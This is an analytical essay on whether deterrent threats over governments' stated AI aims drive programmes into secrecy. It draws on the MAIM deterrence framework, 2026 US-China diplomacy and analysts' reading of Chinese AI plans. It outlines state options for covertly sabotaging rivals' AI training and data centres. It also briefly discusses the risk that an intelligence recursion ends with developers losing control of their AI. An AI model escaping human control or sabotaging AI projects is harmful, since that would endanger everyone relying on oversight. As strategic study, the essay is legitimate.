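# Threatening states over their stated AI aims: does it drive programmes into secrecy?

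## Stated AI aims, deterrent threats and how states check on each other

Deterrence means keeping a state from doing something by threatening to punish it if it does. Strategists worked out most of the theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and some writers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who are respectively an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and Meta's current chief AI officer. They expect a state that seeks supremacy through AI to face threats from its rivals and, if the threats fail, sabotage.

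Governments talk about their AI ambitions in public, and people disagree about how rivals should respond. Some argue that threatening a government over such statements gives it a reason to stop making them, and its rivals then lose information they need to judge what it is building. Others regard the statements as the easiest early warning rivals will ever get, and think it reckless to ignore them.

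A deterrent threat is a promise to punish a state if it does a specified thing, made to discourage it from doing so. The specified thing is called the trigger, or red line, and it can be a statement, an act or a capability. The trigger is an act in "We will strike you if you attack our data centres" and a statement in "We will strike you if you announce that you mean to dominate the world through AI".

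A stated aim is a public statement by a government, or by a company tied to it, of what it wants from AI. For example, Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report that ChinaTechNews republished. Trump had no obligation to anyone to make this statement, and no inspector can check it.

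A formal declaration is a list of facilities, materials or activities that a state gives to a treaty partner or an inspectorate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, must tell the treaty's inspectorate what chemical weapons and production sites they have, and inspectors then compare the list with what they find. Unlike a false boast in a speech, a false declaration breaks the treaty. No treaty of this kind covers AI.

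### How far a stated aim binds a government

Some stated aims tie a government's hands and others hardly touch it. Here they run from the most binding to the least.

1. A funded programme. Money, staff and contracts commit a government in a way that words can't, and cancelling them costs something. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of US GDP by Hendrycks and colleagues' figure. It was also secret, so the heaviest commitment a state can make may come with no stated aim at all.

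2. A national plan. In *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council, the country's cabinet, told every province and ministry to "carefully implement" a plan to give China a "first-mover advantage" in AI. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* sets out its three phases: keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. An order to officials, with dates attached, is a good deal more than a speech, though a plan can still miss its dates or run short of money.

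3. A leader's or minister's speech. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" in an article for state media, as Mint (2026) reported. Chen runs a ministry, so the words carry some weight as policy. They commit no budget, and the next speech can revise them.

4. An advisory body's recommendation. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk gives the commission's definition of AGI: systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. It was the first of 32 recommendations. But the commission only advises Congress, as Axios (2025) explained, and Congress may ignore it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication,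 called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

5. A company chief's plan or forecast. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, under the name "Touch High Project". Mint reports that he also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance". The plan commits Z.AI's money and nobody else's. Whether it counts as a stated aim in the sense used here depends on how closely one thinks Z.AI is tied to Beijing, which had been pushing domestic companies to match Anthropic's Mythos, an American system that finds security flaws automatically.

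This order is a poor guide to which statements should worry a rival most. China's 2017 plan binds the whole Chinese state, but its headline goals concern industry, theory and international rank. Tang's plan, which binds no government, names the line of research that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. A rival also has to distinguish what a state wants from what it can do. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers of China regularly mistake ambitions for achievements.

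### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

American statements about AI have been blunt. In September, Trump posted, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," according to Mint. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not "integrate" AI work with China, because a leader does not open its technology to the other side. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States was proud to be the "world leader in superintelligence" and that his government would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it.

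That last quotation needs careful reading because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, including existing AI. Superintelligence normally means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry was less enthusiastic, saying it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the phrase, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). So an American official who now says the US leads in superintelligence may mean only that American chatbots are better.

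Chinese statements about AI vary with the audience. Xi told an international AI conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that it must stay under human control. Chen's article two months later described AI, in Mint's summary, as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, and listed the dangers of foreign adversaries exploiting it. The day after the article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI down as "fearmongering".

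### The talks, and what either side can check

The two governments also talk to each other. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed on a new round of AI safety talks, and former US officials told the South China Morning Post that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By 21 September the two sides had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and expected no guardrails from a later summit (Political Wire 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). That summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026,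 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or how the two countries would apply them, and that the announcement was new for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. When NBC asked him what guardrails on a "minimum basis" meant, he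 said the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which drew on Reuters.

The firmest-sounding result came from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the competition for AI supremacy would go on as before. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the understanding in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans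 in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

Despite this diplomacy, the two states have very few ways to check on each other. An incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to send. Nothing the leaders have announced obliges either side to declare a data centre or admit an inspector. Each government therefore has to rely on its spies and satellites, and on the other side's public statements.

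### Why rivals would fear a strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers already live under MAIM, whether or not they realise it. They also advise on how to keep the arrangement stable.

The argument begins with the risk that a rival could lose its nuclear deterrent. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that suffers a first strike can still hit back. Advanced AI might remove that ability by finding submarines, pinpointing mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work. The first state to develop such AI could hold a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over all others. Under "subnuclear dominance", by contrast, a state has, say, a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival's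 nuclear deterrent still holds. Superintelligence matters so much in this account because it would speed up all military research at once.

The route they worry about is an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AIs design their successors. Today, by contrast, people do the research with AI's help. In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, which is equivalent to a million researchers. Their argument does not depend on so large a figure. They point out that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, and the lead might then last for years or indefinitely.

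A rival state may fear that the racing state will lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a recursion at full speed. The rival may also fear that the racing state will keep control and have the rival at its mercy. Because either outcome threatens the rival's survival, they conclude that it will act before the project finishes. They cite two nuclear precedents. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the precedents are better evidence that leaders consider such attacks than that they carry them out.

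### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from quiet to violent.

| Rung | What the rival does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads AI developers' workplace messages, breaks into their devices, spies on their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or quietly spoils its training |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacks data centres or the power plants that serve them, deletes code |
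| Kinetic attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants physically |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once, or threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI |

Deterrence is meant to rely mainly on the lower rungs of escalation, such as covert sabotage. Training a large model is erratic even without interference, so an attacker can hide sabotage among ordinary faults. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

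A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them. The paper estimates that construction would then take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still get at the project, and rivals could threaten other targets long before it opened. For the threat to deter, each side must know the steps of escalation in advance and know that the other is ready to take them, so the paper recommends that governments spell them out. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, and predicts that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections.

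The ladder is the clearest part of the scheme, but the event that would start a state up it is harder to identify. The nuclear analogy helps less here than it seems to, because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a research project goes on for years and much depends on what outsiders think it is for.

### What would set off a response

The closest thing to a red line in MAIM is an activity, the intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without people. If that is the trigger, a government can state any aim it likes without provoking a response until the recursion starts. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not always describe the same trigger. They write of sabotage in response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and a bid implies a purpose. They also write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk",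 which makes the rival's belief the trigger. They even describe mutual sabotage as a way for states to constrain one another's intent.

Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the commission's Manhattan Project idea by describing a US desert compound with "the stated goal of developing superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly", and they predict that China would not sit idle. The commission's wording, as quoted by MeriTalk, refers to acquiring AGI. The strategic monopoly is Hendrycks and colleagues' account of the project's purpose, though a rival government could easily infer the same. In one of their scenarios, the American project keeps control of a recursion but achieves neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and Beijing still condemns the bid as a severe escalation even though global power hardly shifts.

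In the desert scenario, satellites can see the compound, and the stated goal only explains it. A threat triggered by words alone is therefore a reading or extension of MAIM, which does not itself propose punishing speech. The extension is understandable, because if a response depends on what a rival believes about a project, anything that changes that belief matters, and a public announcement of purpose is an obvious candidate.

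Tang's plan for Z.AI shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Z.AI has not crossed a red line set at recursive self-improvement, because it has only said that it will invest in self-improving AI, and people are still doing the research. But if the red line covered stated aims, Z.AI may have crossed it at a staff meeting in July. A trigger based on the word "superintelligence" would work even worse, because the American president uses the word for AI in general and would cross the line almost every time he discussed it.

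None of the American and Chinese statements described above contains a threat of sabotage or attack over the other country's stated AI aims. The open threat in the days around the November summit was a response to a US action, not to a stated aim. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. These public statements cannot rule out a private warning over AI aims.

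## The case that threats over stated aims reward silence

Suppose one government warned another, "If you announce that you are building superintelligence, we will sabotage your data centres." The other government could give up the project, or continue it and stop announcing it. People who think the threat would backfire expect the second response. Their reasoning has four steps.

1. A government that states its aim is more likely to face a threat than one that runs the same programme quietly.
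2. Keeping quiet costs little.
3. The government cares more about its programme than about being candid.
4. So it goes quiet, and its rivals know less than they did before they threatened it.

Critics of MAIM have supplied much of this already, though they mostly write about secrecy in general. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that if superintelligence brings global domination, each side has strong reasons for extreme secrecy and heavy counterespionage, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in the Cold War. A state might also spread disinformation to make its progress look smaller than it is. In his example, China releases false information so that Washington will think it less advanced. Arnold expects this to destabilise MAIM, but he also calls it rational, because China would want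 to do everything it could to prevent sabotage. (AI Frontiers is hardly a hostile venue. Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief.)

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Oscar Delaney considers what the United States should do if it thinks that China is very likely to attack and that the United States would back down. He writes that the best strategy may be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". If the United States does not race at all, the threat has worked, but the word "visibly" leaves open the possibility that it is still racing somewhere China can't see.

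### Does speaking raise the risk?

Published arguments for sabotage already rest partly on what AI companies say about themselves. In their defence of MAIM, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) claim that most of the leading AI companies are planning an intelligence recursion, the activity they want to deter. As evidence, they cite two public statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead in AI "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states cannot stake their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. Without these public statements, the case for threatening American data centres would have been a little harder to make.

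Amodei and Altman are not officials, but a rival may not care. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The American government has also made statements of its own. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

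Even defensive statements can be risky. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting American AI, warns that a government that names its data centres as strategic to deter attacks could reveal how valuable and vulnerable they are, and so give an adversary more reason to act.

This makes it plausible that speaking raises the risk, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, David Abecassis asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. American leaders and companies have kept announcing their ambitions since Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in 2025, which suggests that they expect little harm from it.

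Experts also disagree about how likely AGI is to tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash examine this question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Patell and Guest say that estimates of the risk differ dramatically, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and work by Burdette and co-authors at the low one. If the low estimates are right, few governments have a reason to keep quiet about their AI aims.

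A rival might also respond to the programme itself and ignore what is said about it. If China would attack a given American project whatever Washington called it, Washington gains nothing by calling it something else. The argument therefore depends on how much stated aims change the odds of an attack, and that change could be small even where the danger is large.

### What silence costs

A government can easily drop a word from its speeches, but some audiences need to hear the aim. A company that raises money on the promise of superintelligence will find it harder to raise as much, or to hire, if it won't name that purpose. China could hardly have carried out its 2017 plan across the whole state while hiding the plan's goals from the rest of the world. Silence is therefore easiest for a small project with a single funder and hardest for a national campaign.

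Most governments would say something bland about their AI work rather than nothing, and Patell and Guest show why a state with aggressive plans would readily do so. They study how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method they consider is spending money up front to prove its good intentions, but they conclude that this would not work. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it gets the chance to dominate everybody afterwards, so it will always spend the money to look restrained. A state willing to do that would certainly also change the wording of a plan.

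### The programme against candour

Being open about a harmless programme may spare a government a mistaken attack. Whether the government values the programme more than that protection depends on what it thinks superintelligence will bring. Abecassis argues in the MIRI paper that a state which accepts Hendrycks and colleagues' account of the stakes will be extraordinarily motivated to continue. Sabotage would mostly delay such a state. In the strategy exercises he describes, the American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise, though he admits that the sample is small.

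Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues make a sharper version of this objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in order to answer it. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a MAIM attack, so the threat gives it hardly any reason to stop but does give it a reason to hide the programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state that races at all costs. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might also choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. And if it hardened its sites and refused all demands for transparency, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". This is a good reply when rivals can see the state hardening its sites, but it is weaker when the state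 races quietly under another name, because its rivals get no such confirmation until they find out what the project is for.

Not every government would go to such lengths. Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down if China expected American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless and attacked to prevent that. He argues that dominance through AI is not a key priority for the American public, but avoiding nuclear war would be. He adds that a retreating government could avoid admitting its reason by saying it was slowing down over its own safety worries. So even a successful threat could make a government less candid.

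### A model of the choice

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how these considerations combine. All gains and losses are on one scale, on which a state loses 100 if a rival hits it. If the state declares its aim publicly, the rival hits it with probability 0.6, so the expected loss from declaring is 0.6 × 100 = 60.

If the state hides the programme instead, the rival detects it with probability 0.3 and then strikes it. Hiding also delays the work, which adds a loss of 10. The expected loss from hiding is 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40. The state can also abandon the programme and lose only what the programme was worth.

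| Value of the programme | What the state does if it can hide | What the state does if it cannot hide |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 40 | Abandons it | Abandons it |
| 40 to 60 | Continues in silence | Abandons it |
| More than 60 | Continues in silence | Continues and declares its aim |

The threat stops programmes worth less than 40. The rest continue in secret because, whatever a programme is worth, the state loses less by hiding it than by declaring it. Had hiding been impossible, the threat would also have stopped programmes worth between 40 and 60, and those worth more than 60 would have continued openly. After the threat, no state declares a programme, so the rival can't tell which states have given up and which are continuing in secret.

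The general condition is easy to derive. Let V be the value of the programme, p the probability that declaring brings a response, q the probability that the rival detects and hits a hidden programme, L the loss from a hit, and c the cost of hiding. A state that declares can expect V − pL. A state that hides can expect V − qL − c. V is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison, and the state prefers to hide if

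qL + c < pL

A state hides if the probability of detection times the penalty, plus the cost of hiding, is less than the expected penalty for declaring. Equivalently, it hides if c < (p − q)L, where the right-hand side is the amount by which hiding reduces the expected penalty. In the example, hiding reduces it by 30 and costs 10.

With the other numbers fixed, hiding is no longer the better choice once its cost exceeds 30 or the rival's chance of detecting it exceeds 0.5. The 0.3 chance of detection also has to cover the whole life of the programme. If it applied to each year instead, the chance over two years would be 0.51, and hiding (61) would be slightly worse than declaring (60). This makes a long construction project harder to hide than a recursion, which is quicker. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion producing superintelligence within months to years.

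A harsher threat stops more programmes but leads the others to hide. If a hit costs 200 instead of 100, declaring costs 120 and hiding costs 70, so the threat stops every programme worth less than 70 and the rest still hide. If a hit costs only 30, declaring costs 18 and hiding costs 19, so any programme worth more than 18 continues in the open. This counts in favour of MAIM's reliance on the lower rungs of its ladder, since a state may not bother to hide from light sabotage.

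Delaney's estimates give a rough idea of how close the choice between declaring and hiding could be. He puts the chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at about 70%. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months at about 60%. The chance of both is 42%. With p at 0.42, the loss is 42 from declaring and 40 from hiding, which is almost a tie. Delaney is also estimating China's response to an American programme regardless of what Washington says about it, so the part of the risk that silence could remove may be smaller than 42%.

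The example treats a hit as a fixed additional loss, as if the rival threatened the state's power stations or trade. Rehman and colleagues consider a different case, in which the rival destroys the programme and does no other harm. A state that declares then keeps its programme with probability 0.4 and can expect 0.4V, while a state that hides can expect 0.7V − 10. Declaring is always better than stopping, so the threat deters nobody. Hiding is better than declaring when V is more than about 33, so states declare their minor programmes and hide the most valuable ones, which rivals would most want to know about.

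All these results assume that a rival punishes a hidden programme no more severely than an open one, and a heavier penalty for concealment could make declaring the better choice.

### What the rivals lose

Arnold describes two errors that states make when they can't see each other's AI work. The first is a false alarm. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and activate its sabotage plans, when in fact China was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The second is a missed warning, in which American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence unopposed. A state that stops explaining itself makes both errors more likely. Arnold also worries that each side will decide it must strike first, and a rival's silence would not calm that fear.

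Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold by name. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame advanced AI for this, not MAIM. They argue that rivals would spy on and fear each other whether or not anyone had published a theory of deterrence. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fully answer the backfire argument, which is about the extra secrecy that a threat adds. Even if rivals already have poor visibility into each other's programmes, threats can make it worse.

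They also expect threats to push states towards transparency, since states won't rush to adopt verification without a strong cause. Abecassis finds this circular, because a rival has to be able to see a red line to threaten a state for crossing it, and the threat is supposed to produce the transparency that would let the rival see it. The only way out he can find is to threaten other things, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the state agrees to inspections. He calls that unprecedented, and he would want the closest scrutiny of any transparency granted under such pressure.

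### Hiding the aim and hiding the facility

So far, "hiding" has meant two different things. A state can hide its aim by concealing or renaming the purpose of data centres it leaves in plain view, or hide its facility by concealing that the site, the chips or the work exist.

Hiding the aim is easy because the same research fits several descriptions. Arnold notes that all the major American AI companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while China's top companies speak of the national strategy of global AI leadership by 2030. He does not claim that the Chinese companies chose these words out of fear. Their ambitions may be more modest, but an outsider could not tell from the words alone. Abecassis points out that a company that trains a model to be very good at programming is probably also making it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. A government could therefore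 truthfully describe a step towards recursive self-improvement as a better tool for software engineers.

Hiding a facility is much harder. Burying a data centre causes a long delay, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the sites are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think hiding one could become easier if developers learn to spread the computing over many sites. They also say the United States could deliberately make its progress hard to judge so that an enemy would not know where or how to strike. In the comments under their article, a reader who defended MAIM conceded that a state wanting to subvert it would find it attractive to conceal its activities and progress.

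The cost may also fall with time. A commenter on Delaney's essay estimates that if the efficiency of AI training keeps improving about threefold a year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years. A state could put a run of that size almost anywhere. The estimate is an extrapolation, and it leaves out the computing needed to run the model afterwards. Still, treaty designers take secret sites seriously. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with an international agreement, including a group for detecting covert projects.

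In the model, a state will pay up to 30 to cut its risk from 0.6 to 0.3. Burying a data centre could easily cost more than that, but renaming a project costs close to zero, so it is worth doing if it lowers the risk even slightly. A state under threat can therefore be expected to change how it describes its projects long before it moves its data centres. Its rivals would still see the data centres but would no longer be told what they were for.

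A threat that punishes only announcements also fails to stop any programme. A state that stops announcing its aims runs no risk and loses nothing by staying silent. Both terms on the left of the condition are then zero, so even a programme worth 5 continues. To stop any programme, the rival has to be ready to act on something other than what the state says.

### Secrecy against spies

States kept AI secrets before anyone threatened sabotage, because they feared theft. If they would go silent anyway, threats add little secrecy. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives this objection some support. It reports that the leading AI companies had already stopped publishing their advances. It also describes how the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 not to publish their work on nuclear fission, in case Nazi Germany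 used it to build a bomb first. Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared being copied, without any threat of attack.

But fear of theft leads people to hide different things. Aschenbrenner wants companies to guard their model weights and their algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas that make training work. A spy who steals either can save years of effort, but gains little from learning that a company is building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner notes that the American companies openly proclaimed that goal while trying, badly in his view, to protect their weights and secrets. So a threat over a state's aim gives it a reason to hide the aim that espionage does not.

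Fear of theft has also produced less secrecy than one might expect. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind, perhaps the most secure of the companies, rated its own security at level 0, when level 4 was needed for a chance of resisting the most capable states. In 2025 Arnold still called security at American companies "shockingly lax", and Hendrycks and Khoja agreed. The companies therefore had plenty of room to become more secretive if threatened.

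When companies protect themselves against spies, going quiet adds less of a burden. Suppose a state in the model has already accepted the full delay of 10 to keep thieves out. Going quiet then adds only the risk of detection, which is 30. Programmes worth between 30 and 40, which the threat would otherwise have stopped, go ahead in silence. Patell and Guest note a similar problem with verification, which becomes particularly difficult if developers want to keep their methods from foreign rivals.

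Governments are also getting contradictory advice. Aschenbrenner wants data centres as secure as the best-protected military bases, so that China cannot steal what is inside. Delaney observes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should recommend less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and their cyberattacks will succeed. A government that followed Aschenbrenner's advice only to prevent theft would look, from outside, much like the hardened, uncooperative state that Hendrycks and Khoja would judge hostile.

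## The case that stated aims are the cheapest early warning

The backfire argument matters only if rivals learn something useful from each other's stated aims. Analysts who study Chinese AI think they learn a great deal from these statements at almost no cost.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a recent example. On 25 June 2026 it announced that it would at least double the size of every department, and told applicants that "Humanity is on the eve of AGI," according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, then examined the job adverts in The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). DeepSeek wanted engineers to train an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to find security flaws in software. Applicants had to be able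 to write code that exploits such flaws. The company also wanted people to buy chips and run data centres, with two of those posts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia.

Anyone with a browser could read DeepSeek's adverts, which appeared before the company had released an agent of its own. They also revealed a purpose that a photograph could not. Huawei and Alibaba have computing centres in Ulanqab too, and a satellite image of another one would not show that its owner wants software to find other people's security flaws. However, one advert listed a "Cybersecurity Special Project" without explaining what it was for, and defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do.

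A programme's purpose matters more in AI than it did with earlier weapons because AI capability is so hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. Abecassis adds in his MIRI critique that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A rival that waits for proof of capability may be waiting for evidence that even the developers don't have.

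### Checking an announcement against the research

China's 2017 AI plan named general AI as a way to lead the world in the field. To find out whether Chinese scientists were really working on it, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) listed a dozen research areas that general AI would probably need, including memory, reasoning and learning from very few examples. For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, they searched Chinese and English publications from 2018 to 2022 and found 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors, covering every area on the list. CSET concluded that China's claims were genuine.

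An earlier CSET study had picked out 20 Chinese organisations whose public statements showed a focus on AGI. Seventeen of them had papers in the later study, averaging 25.2 each, compared with 3.9 for Chinese institutions as a whole. So the organisations that talked about AGI were also publishing the relevant research. Part of this result comes from the method. The analysts searched for papers by leading scientists they already knew from previous work, which made familiar institutions more likely to turn up, and discarded thousands of papers on routine subjects such as self-driving cars. CSET acknowledges that the study shows the research existed, but not how much of China's AI effort went into it.

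The study concentrated on methods that imitate human thinking or the brain, rather than on large language models. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, made its name with a language model. A reader of the 2017 plan had more than seven years' notice that China wanted to lead in AI, but little idea which company or method would bring it close to doing so.

Stated aims are free to read, but checking them takes work. The CSET team needed specialists, two languages and an eight-step procedure, and it warned that it could not keep this up without a national programme. In 2022 CSET built a prototype "watchboard" to track, and perhaps forecast, Chinese AI developments from data on people, institutions and research. According to CSET, China has used open sources in the same way for decades. Arnold assumes in his AI Frontiers article that China follows OpenAI, Google and Anthropic closely.

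### Who has to hear the aim

A large programme needs other people's money and labour, and those people want to know what they are paying for or working on. Zhipu, the company that also trades as Z.AI, shows this best. In 2025 it earned 724 million yuan and lost 3.18 billion, according to Caixin (2026), which is more than four yuan lost for every yuan earned. Nobody buys shares in such a company for its present income. When it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, TechNode (2026) called it the first public company in the world with AGI foundation models as its core business. (A foundation model is a large general model on which other products run.)

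According to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, buyers in Hong Kong applied for more than 1,100 times the shares on offer to them, and Zhipu raised about $552 million. It promised in its prospectus to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on general-purpose AI models. It has since planned a second listing, in Shanghai, and would spend 12 billion of the 15 billion yuan raised there on developing models. Semafor describes this as funding for Zhipu's "AGI quest".

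Zhipu could hardly have sold these shares to the public without explaining its business. But eleven large investors, who agreed to buy in advance, took more than two-thirds of the Hong Kong offering by value, and a company can brief eleven investors in private. A Chinese company can also describe an AGI programme to foreigners in terms that sound like ordinary business software, because the same Chinese phrase can be translated as "general purpose AI" or "general artificial intelligence", and CSET uses both.

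DeepSeek's history suggests that a small company can put off explaining itself for quite a while. It had fewer than 200 employees when it became famous, and it held no major funding round until 2026. Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) connects its recruitment drive to that first round, and the company then had to tell thousands of strangers what it was working on. Nobody has shown that the line about AGI attracted any recruits or investors, and DeepSeek could probably drop it and lose little. Hiring someone to write exploit code without mentioning exploit code would be much harder, unless the company recruited by word of mouth.

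Companies also state their aims to existing staff, and those statements can become public. The press soon reported Tang Jie's plan for self-improving AI, which he had announced to Z.AI's employees, and a letter he wrote in January about X-Lab, a new unit that TechNode says fits the company's long-term AGI roadmap. Z.AI had more than 800 staff by mid-2025, according to The Strategist, and it is hard to keep anything confidential among that many people.

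Legislators may be the hardest people to hide a programme's aims from. The US commission that wanted a programme to race to AGI had to name AGI when it asked Congress for funding. Congress funded the original Manhattan Project when most of its members did not know what the money was for, but that was during a world war.

### The price of ignoring a stated aim

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This could make war less likely, since governments won't attack a project they don't believe in. It could also leave them unprepared if the project succeeds. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) finds that American policy on Chinese AI already lacks basic analysis. When he wrote, the US Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, all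 of them weeks or months late.

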